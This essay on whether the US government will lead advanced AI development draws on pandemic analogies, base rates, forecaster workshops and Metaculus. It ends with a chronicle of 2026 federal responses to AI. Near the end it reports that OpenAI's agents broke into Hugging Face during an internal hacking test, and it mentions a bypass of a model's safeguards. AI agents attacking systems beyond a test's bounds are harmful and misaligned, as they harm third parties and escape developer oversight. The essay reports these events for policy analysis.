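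The ventilator order was less coercive than it sounded. GM had already begun working with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, when Trump invoked the DPA, and twelve days later GM signed a $489 million contract for 30,000 machines. If a case is classified by its most controlling step, the federal response counts as legal compulsion. That label would mislead a forecaster, because the government distributed nearly all the money as subsidies and contracts.

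### A slow start or a strong reaction

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, drew pessimistic conclusions from the pandemic's first months. She was considering a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over years. By the definition she borrows, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Gradual change should give governments time to learn from smaller problems, act on warnings and agree that the danger is real. She argues that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most governments wasted them.

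Health officials had learned from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, but the new virus also passed between people without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the epidemic was still mostly in China. Well into March, many people said the disease was no worse than flu. Krakovna expects a similar delay with AI, because skeptics keep deciding that each new advance isn't real AI, and anyone who urges early action comes across as panicking. She later added, more hopefully, that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so smaller AI disasters might also teach them something.

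The June 2020 LessWrong essay *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* agrees that governments prepared badly but focuses on forecasters, many of whom underestimated how strongly people would react once the danger was close. On March 1, Wei Dai, a prominent contributor to the forum, predicted that 190–760 million people would eventually die. By June, the forecasting firm Good Judgment put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1 percent. British behavioral scientists had advised their government that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but the public mostly did. The essay attributes the strong reaction to an aversion to immediate danger that governments and individuals share, and that fades when the danger recedes.

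That account only partly supports Aschenbrenner's prediction of a late and forceful response. People stayed at home in 2020 because they could picture themselves or their parents in a hospital bed within weeks. A classified briefing about a model's test results would not frighten most of them in the same way. Aschenbrenner's prediction also requires the response to stay forceful for years, longer than aversion to immediate danger lasts.

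### Doubling in days and doubling in months

In early March 2020 the number of cases outside China was growing tenfold roughly every ten days, or doubling about every three, according to Hot Air's *We are about to find out how robust civilization is* (2020). Suppose 100 people are infected when officials receive a convincing report, and the government needs 30 days to act. By then the number of infected people has doubled ten times, to 102,400.

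Now suppose that the best AI system can finish tasks that take a person ten hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If the same government again takes 30 days to respond to a convincing report, the system will by then be able to handle tasks of about twelve hours.

| Time before the government acts | Infections, starting from 100 | Length of AI task, starting from 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
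| One week | 504 | 10.4 hours |
| 30 days | 102,400 | 11.9 hours |
| 440 days, as for the Department of Homeland Security | Everyone on Earth, after about 79 days | 127 hours |
| 38 months, as for the Manhattan Project | Everyone on Earth | 7,240 hours, or more than three working years |

In this example, a week's delay multiplies infections by five but lengthens the task AI can do by only 4 percent. In March 2020, governors could see the harm from waiting grow every day. Officials dealing with AI could postpone a decision every week for three years without any single delay seeming harmful, and by the end the system could do a task more than 700 times as long. The example therefore gives a reason to doubt that AI will push Congress to pass something like the CARES Act within weeks, even if AI's total progress is just as dramatic.

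The calculation omits factors that change its result in both directions. It treats the government's reaction time as fixed, although officials hurry when they are afraid. It also doesn't account for epidemics slowing down. In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan, who hosts a technology talk show, objects that infections followed a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. He thinks AI has more room to grow but will reach ordinary life in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks between them. People also slowed the virus by staying at home whenever cases rose, whereas they will probably use AI more as it improves.

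The length of the tasks AI systems can complete does not measure harm. Harm could stay near zero as the tasks get longer, then jump when a system becomes able to break into a bank or help make a pathogen. In that case, the public would have much less warning than it had in 2020.

### Deaths, payments and lobbyists

Many people first encountered the analogy in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI writing company, compared the state of AI to the pandemic in February 2020 in an essay called *Something Big Is Happening*. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the essay gained more than 60 million views within days. Shumer was warning readers about their jobs rather than forecasting federal policy, but his critics' objections also apply to policy.

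Pavón points out in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus did not respond to human institutions, whereas markets, regulation, purchasing rules and liability law all affect how AI spreads. These institutions slow AI's spread and also make it easier to stop. Governments could not order the virus to stop spreading, so they had to restrict hundreds of millions of people. They could restrict AI by giving orders to a few companies, with far less disruption to the public. Forecasters who expect AI restrictions as broad as those of 2020 may be picturing the wrong kind of action.

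Covid deaths were also easy to count. Doctors argued about whether some patients had died of the virus or with it, but hospitals and states published totals every day, so politicians could see whether deaths were rising. When the government acted on March 27, the country had about 1,500 confirmed deaths and 100,000 confirmed cases. Nobody publishes a daily total of harm from AI, and as with the cyberattacks described above, investigators may not agree that AI caused a particular harm.

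Economic harm from AI would be easier to count. *The COVID-19 Economic Shock (2020–2021)* puts the job losses of March and April 2020 at 22 million. On March 26, a day before the CARES Act became law, the Labor Department reported that 3.3 million people had applied for unemployment benefits in one week, almost five times the previous record. The government could pay people quickly because every state already had an unemployment office and the Internal Revenue Service already had millions of taxpayers' bank details. The IRS sent the first payments about two weeks after Trump signed the law. If AI suddenly put millions of people out of work, Congress could use the same tools, so the pandemic is good evidence that the government would send emergency checks. The government has no comparable tool for a model that escapes its developer's control.

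Aschenbrenner takes the trillions spent in 2020 as a sign that Congress will appropriate trillions "for chips and power". But most of that money went to households, companies and local governments to replace lost income. Operation Warp Speed, the closest thing to a government technology project, cost about $18 billion, less than 1 percent of the CARES Act. Pandemic spending is therefore weak evidence that Congress would spend trillions to build something.

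Nobody lobbied for the virus itself, either, though restaurants, airlines and churches fought particular restrictions. AI has support from shareholders, customers and elected officials. Chilson and Frazier, who work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, describe AI as an opportunity rather than an epidemic to wait out. They complain that essays like Shumer's spread fear, which puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI. In 2020 the companies that suffered most wanted compensation, and Congress gave it to them. An AI company facing restrictions would more likely want Congress to remove the restrictions.

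### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A drug company usually tests a vaccine in small trials, then large ones, and builds production lines only after it knows the vaccine works. This limits the company's financial risk but takes years. Under Operation Warp Speed, these steps overlapped, and the government bore much of the cost if a vaccine failed.

Officials chose six vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that the failure of one company or method would not end the program. They paid for factories and doses while the large trials were still running. You On AI's *Operation Warp Speed*, a critical account, reports that Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and Pfizer a $2 billion advance order. Pfizer paid for its own research, and the government owed it the $2 billion only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. The companies owned their products and ran their own factories.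 An Army general and a former drug executive led the program, which used DPA priority ratings to get the companies scarce supplies.

The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine 210 days after Trump announced the program and Moderna's a week later. It authorized Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. The vaccines from AstraZeneca and Sanofi were never authorized in the United States, but officials had not needed to know in advance which two would not be. They missed their target of producing 300 million doses by January 2021, and the companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

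Like NASA and the PATRIOT Act, Operation Warp Speed built on earlier work. Government scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on March 16, two months before the program began. The FDA's power to authorize vaccines in an emergency came from a 2004 law that followed the 2001 anthrax attacks, and a 2005 law protected manufacturers from most lawsuits.

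Laye's July 2025 article in the Washington Examiner proposes an AI program modeled on the government's COVID-19 vaccine program. Its goal would be an automated researcher that could compress ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define that goal and the tests for reaching it, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, protect the companies from foreign spies, and manage what they disclose. Laye is certain that the effort would succeed within a year, but his only evidence is the speed of the vaccine program.

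His plan omits the advance order, which was the most distinctive part of Warp Speed. Pfizer and Moderna might have had no buyers if the pandemic had faded or a competitor had finished first. AI companies already have customers, and they build datacenters before they know how good the next model will be, so an advance order would pay them to take a risk they take anyway. The government could still help with security and electricity, where companies depend on it.

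Warp Speed's design would suit products that AI companies have less reason to make. For example, officials could promise to buy software that protects water utilities from AI-assisted hackers, and pay whichever developers passed a test. Writing the test would be the hard part. FDA reviewers had decades of practice judging vaccines and could measure whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Officials would also have to answer the complaint in You On AI's account that Warp Speed left the public with the risk and private companies with the profit. Voters would probably object more strongly if the companies were already among the richest in the world.

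### After the emergency

During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials distributed about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile. They did not replace most of them, so hospitals ran short in 2020. In September 2021 President Biden proposed a $65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress funded little of it. Peter Marks, an FDA official who helped originate Warp Speed, told the Covid Crisis Group, which wrote *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023), that by the end of 2022 the country seemed to be repeating the mistakes of spring 2020. The group was led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission. It had hoped to prepare the way for a similar national commission on the pandemic, but Congress never created one.

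Opposition to the emergency measures outlasted them. By the autumn of 2021, more than half the states had passed laws limiting the emergency powers of governors or health officials. The Supreme Court ended a federal ban on evictions in August 2021, and the following January it blocked a rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested. In both cases the majority thought officials had read old laws too broadly. Prices also rose quickly. UC Davis' *Did Economic Predictions of COVID-19 Pan Out?* calls the inflow of money in 2021 a recipe for inflation, and notes that vaccine hesitancy took root and still exists.

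The Brownstone Institute's book, an example of the backlash, treats the politicians of both parties who celebrated the CARES Act as a single "regime" and describes March 2020 as the end of the previous world. By 2025 some senior officials were sympathetic to such views. Trump, who had launched Warp Speed, made the vaccine critic Robert F. Kennedy Jr. his health secretary. That August Kennedy canceled 22 federal mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Pfizer and Moderna had used mRNA in their COVID-19 vaccines.

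A scenario that begins with an AI emergency should therefore continue past the first year. If officials relied on old laws to restrict AI, courts might overturn the orders within months. The president's opponents could campaign against a costly response if the disaster did not recur. If a worse disaster came five years later, officials might have less public trust and fewer powers than the first time.

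The pandemic did not quickly change the rules for dangerous research. *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Soares, 2022) uses gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly, to test whether governments learn from disasters. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who favors halting the development of superintelligence, had urged people to treat a ban on it as practice for regulating AI. He argues that, whether or not a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, such research benefits few people and has almost no money behind it. If governments could not ban it after millions of deaths, he sees little hope that they would restrain AI, which has huge commercial forces behind it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that one failure does not prove the case hopeless, since governments have taken strong action against other threats.

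If Anyone Builds It repeated Soares's argument in August 2025, but noted that the United States did seem inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research. Trump had ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous work of this kind that May. The order came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that blamed the virus on a Chinese laboratory. Limits on AI might likewise have to wait until a party that blames the AI companies wins power.

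International action was just as slow. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and the United States, which was leaving the organization, did not join. By contrast, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that studies when disasters lead to treaties. They could move that quickly because an international nuclear agency already had the experts and the standing to draft the conventions. A scenario in which the United States signs an AI treaty within months of a disaster would be more believable if an AI agency with that kind of standing already existed.

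## Counting many precedents instead of choosing one

People remember the Manhattan Project, the Moon landing, the PATRIOT Act and the CARES Act because the government took enormous action each time, so these cases are a poor guide to how often it does so. A writer who picks a past crisis for its dramatic outcome and then uses it to predict a dramatic outcome for AI has assumed the answer by choosing the case.

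Suppose 50 new technologies caught officials' attention over a century and the government took charge of ten. A forecaster using the full list would estimate about a 20 percent chance that the government will take charge of AI, while a writer who remembers only the ten it took charge of will expect it to do the same with AI. The 50 technologies are a reference class, a set of past cases that share a relevant feature with the case being forecast. The 20 percent is the base rate, the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. Researchers have compiled lists like this to forecast government control of AI, and their answers depend heavily on which cases they include.

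### How well people reason from analogies

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) studies how leaders reason from a few vivid cases. It uses documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials relied most on the analogy of the Korean War, in which the United States had stopped a communist invasion. From Korea they inferred that the stakes were high and that American troops could succeed. They also remembered that China had entered that war in 1950, and Khong thinks this helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited number of troops over harsher options.

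George Ball, the under secretary of state, had attacked the comparison between Vietnam and Korea in a memo of October 1964. In Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government, against an army of 100,000 that had crossed a border. None of this was true in South Vietnam. Ball thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote Johnson a memo arguing that the French case did not apply. Khong concludes that policymakers tend to choose analogies by surface similarity and keep them even when the evidence contradicts them.

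In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, advised officials to separate what is known about the present situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then list its likenesses to and differences from the past case. Ball's memo was in effect a list of differences. Such a list would also have helped in 1976, when fear of another 1918 flu lay behind President Ford's vaccination campaign, because doctors by then had antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many of the 1918 victims. The method makes a bad analogy easier to spot, but it doesn't specify how many differences are too many, and Neustadt and May did not test whether people who used it made better predictions.

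Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a procedure of this kind. Green describes the steps in *Structured analogies in forecasting*. Experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the target situation, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, rather than the experts, then derives the forecast from these answers.

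A scenario writer could use the procedure to ask what Washington would do after an AI agent blacked out a regional power grid. Suppose an expert lists three analogies and rates their similarity out of ten:

- The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 gets a 7. An existing agency issued an order.
- The September 11 attacks get a 4. Congress passed major laws.
- The 1993 World Trade Center bombing gets a 3. Little changed.

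An administrator who relies on the closest analogy would forecast an order from an existing regulator. If asked only for a prediction, the same administrator might have thought of September 11 and considered no other precedent.

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the procedure on eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a corporate takeover fight and a quarrel between countries over water. Experts were right 32 percent of the time using unaided judgment, little better than chance, and 46 percent of the time using structured analogies. Accuracy reached 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration did not improve accuracy.

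These figures come from small samples. About forty experts made some 60 solo forecasts with the procedure and just under 100 without it, so luck could account for part of the 14-point gap, and the 60 percent applies to only some of the experts. The conflicts were also easier to forecast than AI policy because each had a short list of possible outcomes. The finding about experience is still useful because, although nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, a scenario writer could ask people who ran AIG for the Treasury or placed the ventilator orders in 2020.

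Students who role-played the parties in the same eight conflicts did better than most of the experts. Their role-plays ended in the real outcome 62 percent of the time, while game theorists were right about a third of the time. This gives some support to the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, although the players in those exercises had to invent much of their situation, while Green and Armstrong's students received theirs in writing.

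### Eleven people and 35 innovations

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to quantify government control of AI in 2025. The organizers invited 26 of 82 candidates, and eleven took part, the number the organizers wanted. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts had collectively worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

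The organizers defined advanced AI, which they called AIR-10, as a system that makes research on AI algorithms go ten times as fast. In principle, one could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which was which. Participants assumed that someone in the United States had built the first such system by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project had built and acquired it. A project counted as government-led only if it met the strict test applied above to the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

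The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which asks people to forecast alone, look at one another's reasons, discuss them and forecast again. It does not make them agree. Between the individual forecasts and the discussion, the participants received data on 35 American innovations, sorted into five reference classes:

| Reference class | Government-led share | Why AI might belong in it |
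|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1 percent of GDP | 78% | It may be extremely expensive |
| Ambitious goals of a scientific or engineering field | 63% | It is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It can do both good and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% | It is the same technology |

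The organizers also supplied a tool that let each participant choose how much weight to give each class. It uses a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership, then predicts the result for a technology that has all the features. With equal weights it gave 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent. A simple average of the five shares would give 52 percent.

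The participants' final average was 34 percent. The policy experts averaged 40 percent and the professional forecasters 28 percent, so the forecasters ended up furthest from the historical data, although their work relies most on base rates. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Because intervals are rarely given for probabilities, the organizers defined this one as the range in which a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information would probably put the answer. Three other statistical methods of combining the estimates gave broadly similar results.

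The participants also divided the 34 percent among five forms of project:

| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization partway through the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one private lab | 3% |

Four participants favored a consortium because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner among the companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, whereas most other forms would need a huge appropriation from Congress. The figure for a government laboratory is low because such laboratories trail far behind the companies in talent and computing power. Three people thought the political climate ruled out nationalization, and one, like jhallard, expected employees to resign in protest. Five said that legal compulsion would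 become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

These categories are narrower than they sound. In the workshop, nationalization meant that a private lab began the project and a government laboratory finished it. A takeover before the project began would count as a government laboratory, and a takeover after the model was complete would not count as a government-led project. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system that already existed, once officials saw its importance. The other 66 percent therefore includes futures with heavy regulation, federal shareholdings and even a takeover of a finished model, so it is not the chance that Washington leaves AI companies alone.

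The participants also estimated a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run a government-led project. A forecast based on the historical cases would have been 77 percent, but the organizers had not calculated that figure before the workshop.

### Why the historical data changed so little

Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall forecast because of the historical data, and three of them mentioned the megaprojects in particular. The workshop report found that the revisions were fairly small on average. The first forecasts also predicted the final ones very well, with an R² of 0.9, but this is weaker evidence that the changes were small, because R² measures whether people kept their positions relative to one another. It would have been 1 if all eleven had added 20 points. No one can separate the effect of the data from that of the other participants'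 forecasts, which became visible in the same phase.

The data gave participants little reason to abandon their views. The shares ranged from 23 to 78 percent, so someone who started at 25 percent could treat AI as another software industry, and someone who started at 70 percent could treat it as a megaproject. The tool's interval was so wide that it included almost any moderate forecast. The data might have changed the minds of participants who thought government leadership was nearly impossible, and it did have some effect on them. The two people with the lowest final forecasts widened their intervals, one from 2–16 to 0–35 percent and the other from 0–25 to 1–40 percent.

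The participants' reasons for expecting private development also had little to do with how often the government had led past projects. Four thought officials would prefer a supporting role because they believe in markets or lack expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before the government had organized anything. One doubted that officials would find a faster research assistant alarming enough to act on. These are claims about the present, so a list of past inventions would not refute them.

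The discussion did not produce agreement either. The average interval was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end. Three hours may be too short to change people's minds on such a large question, but according to the report, forecasters and experts had also failed to agree in a much longer forecasting tournament on existential risk.

### A separate count

Another researcher estimated the base rate from Bill Anderson-Samways's list of innovations, which runs from 1886 to 2023 and includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific goals and dual-use technologies. In this count, the government controls an innovation if it can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. This test is looser than the workshop's because it doesn't require the government to acquire the final system.

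The totals contain fractions because some innovations had several developers who shared control:

| Group of innovations | Number | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Billion-dollar projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A project counts as billion-dollar if its cost, as a share of GDP at the time, would equal at least a billion dollars in today's economy. The researcher found no clear decline in government control over the period, but with so few cases, a moderate decline would be hard to detect.

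Advanced AI will probably be expensive, so the researcher suggested counting each costly project three times. The eight costly projects then become 24, of which nine were under government control. Adding the 19.5 cheaper projects, of which 4.7 were under government control, gives 13.7 out of 43.5, or 31 percent. The weight of three is a guess, but changing it makes little difference. Counting each costly project ten times gives 35 percent. Leaving out the cheaper projects entirely gives only 38 percent, so on this list, cost alone cannot make government control of AI more likely than not.

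The researcher combined the wartime and peacetime rates in the same way, using forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Assuming a decade of cold war with China gave about 30 percent, and assuming a decade of peace gave about 20 percent. The choice between these assumptions matters more to scenario writers than any other in the calculation, because both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* assume an intense rivalry with China, but that assumption raises the estimate by only about ten percentage points.

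The 28 percent is lower than the workshop's shares of 40 to 63 percent for the same three kinds of technology, partly because the separate count included innovations that were not purely American, such as the Standard Model of particle physics and the Human Genome Project. The workshop's organizers left these out. The US government could hardly have controlled an invention made in Europe, so including such inventions lowers the share under its control. The 28 percent is therefore too low an estimate for anyone who already assumes that an American lab will build the first AGI.

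The two exercises are not independent evidence, because they classify many of the same inventions. Their headline figures of 28 and 34 percent are also close partly by coincidence. The 28 percent figure is a historical frequency, while the 34 percent figure is a judgment by people who had looked at higher historical frequencies and mostly set them aside.

### Disputed cases

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called the data "sketchy". The list showed no government control over the airplane, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. It showed none over the decoding of the human genome either, although federal agencies had initiated, directed and largely paid for that work. The critic also thought the selection was arbitrary, because it put a whole field such as nanotechnology alongside a single experiment on a virus, and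 included the Standard Model but not relativity or quantum mechanics.

The researcher replied that most of the labels were Anderson-Samways's, and that he had coded the airplane by its inventors, the Wright brothers, who did not work for the government. The researcher added that individual labels might be wrong but should be roughly right on average, and that other important innovations were missing mostly for lack of time. The critic answered that by this logic the government could never control AI, because scientists invented neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s with minimal government involvement. The government's role even then is debatable, since the Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network. The researcher granted that a better study would code each stage of a technology separately, but thought a mixture of stages was reasonable because nobody knows whether the crucial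 step toward AGI will be a discovery, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing tools.

The critic is right about the consequences. If the airplane and the genome both counted as fully government-controlled, the overall rate would rise from 28 to 35 percent. Both presumably belong among the peacetime cases, since the Wright brothers flew in 1903 and scientists finished the genome in 2003. The peacetime rate would then be 36 percent, slightly above the wartime rate, and the finding that rivalry makes government control more common would disappear. The cost comparison is equally fragile. If one of the three government-controlled billion-dollar projects were private, the rate for costly projects would fall to 25 percent, almost the same as for cheap ones.

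The airplane's classification should probably stay as it is, because a forecast about who builds the first AGI is more like a question about the Wright brothers than one about wartime bomber factories. The genome is harder to classify, and there are three defensible ways to treat it. The critic counts it as a government project, the list has it as outside US government control, and the workshop's organizers excluded it because other countries took part.

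A smaller finding, that contractors completed only 22 percent of the innovations the government controlled, depends on similar judgments. The researcher counted the people on the Manhattan Project as government workers, whatever their other affiliations. But DuPont and the University of California ran two of its most important sites, and a forecaster who classified them as contractors would get a higher figure. The 22 percent is therefore not good evidence that an AI project would bypass private companies.

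All of these lists cover inventions rather than crises, so they are relevant to whether the government will build AGI but cannot show how often a terrorist attack, a bank failure or an epidemic leads to a major law. That would require a list of shocks, including those after which Congress did nothing, which are much harder to find because they left no statute.

### Lower estimates on Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, have long been lower than the workshop's. When the workshop's organizers looked in 2025, the forecast was a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI." On Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), which appears to be the same question, the government's chance was 15 percent that July, compared with 76 percent for a for-profit company.

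Metaculus also has a 2021 question on whether the research group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project. The estimate was 10 percent in February 2025 and 11 percent on October 26, 2026. It barely moved even though, between those dates, the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic and the government became a large shareholder in Intel. The estimate may be steady partly because few people revisit the question, as only seven more people made a forecast in those 20 months.

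The wording of the questions can't easily explain the full gap between 11 and 34 percent. Metaculus would count a Chinese state project as well as an American one, and it allows AGI to arrive after 2035, which would give officials more time to organize. Both differences should make its figure higher than the workshop's. The definitions of advanced AI differ too, but the volunteers also seem to think that companies are much further ahead than the workshop's participants did.

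The same volunteers do expect some kind of national project. The median answer to Anthony's (2020) question, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, was November 2027 in the autumn of 2025 and February 2028 a year later. The site's median date for the first general AI system was then November 2030. If both medians are right, a national project would have almost three years to work on AGI, yet the forecasters give any government project only about one chance in nine of building it first. They may expect an effort like the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but which leaves the leading models to the companies.

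Forecasters give higher odds to milder forms of control. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025) put the chance at 20 percent. That question covers companies of any importance, so control of a minor one might be enough, whereas the workshop counted only the project that produced the first AIR-10. A government takeover of one struggling AI company would therefore be compatible with all of these forecasts, including the lowest.

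## The federal response to AI in 2026, measured against the precedents

In 2026 federal officials began to treat particular AI models as security problems, so forecasters can compare the precedents with what the government did. By December 4 it had cut foreigners off from one company's best models for 18 days and signed an accord with six developers. Congress had passed no law on the safety of AI models.

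### Mythos, the June order and an 18-day ban

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners. On April 7 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the chief executives of five major banks about it, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks were taking precautions. In a June letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics replied that his department had left banks more exposed by cutting the number of examiners.

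The White House then drafted an executive order on advanced models. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives but canceled the event because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that he signed a new version on June 2 without a ceremony.

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency had 60 days to decide which models qualify, and that the order creates no licensing requirement. Some developers had already agreed in May to give the Commerce Department early access. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that the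 order came 17 months after Trump revoked President Biden's AI order. Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. It said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that it had seen the method reveal only minor, known software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive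 the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department about the models. The department let about 100 organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

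### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to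 others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July incident, so the incident cannot have prompted it.

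AI legislation did not advance before the election. In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

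### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball lists its main points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking. They also agreed to outside audits and to a board committee that would review the results.

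Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start and that the companies would do more. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, and this one does bind federal agencies. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must now write "super intelligence" in their letters, reports and public statements, and an Air Force command already has a data and super intelligence officer, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

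On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC chairman (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days to report, until around February 1, 2027. It resembles the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, though it appeared a year earlier than the committee does in the story. The fictional committee decides whether a company may continue its research, but nobody has given the Force that power.

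### The election and the December deadlines

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, with majorities of 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and datacenters a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

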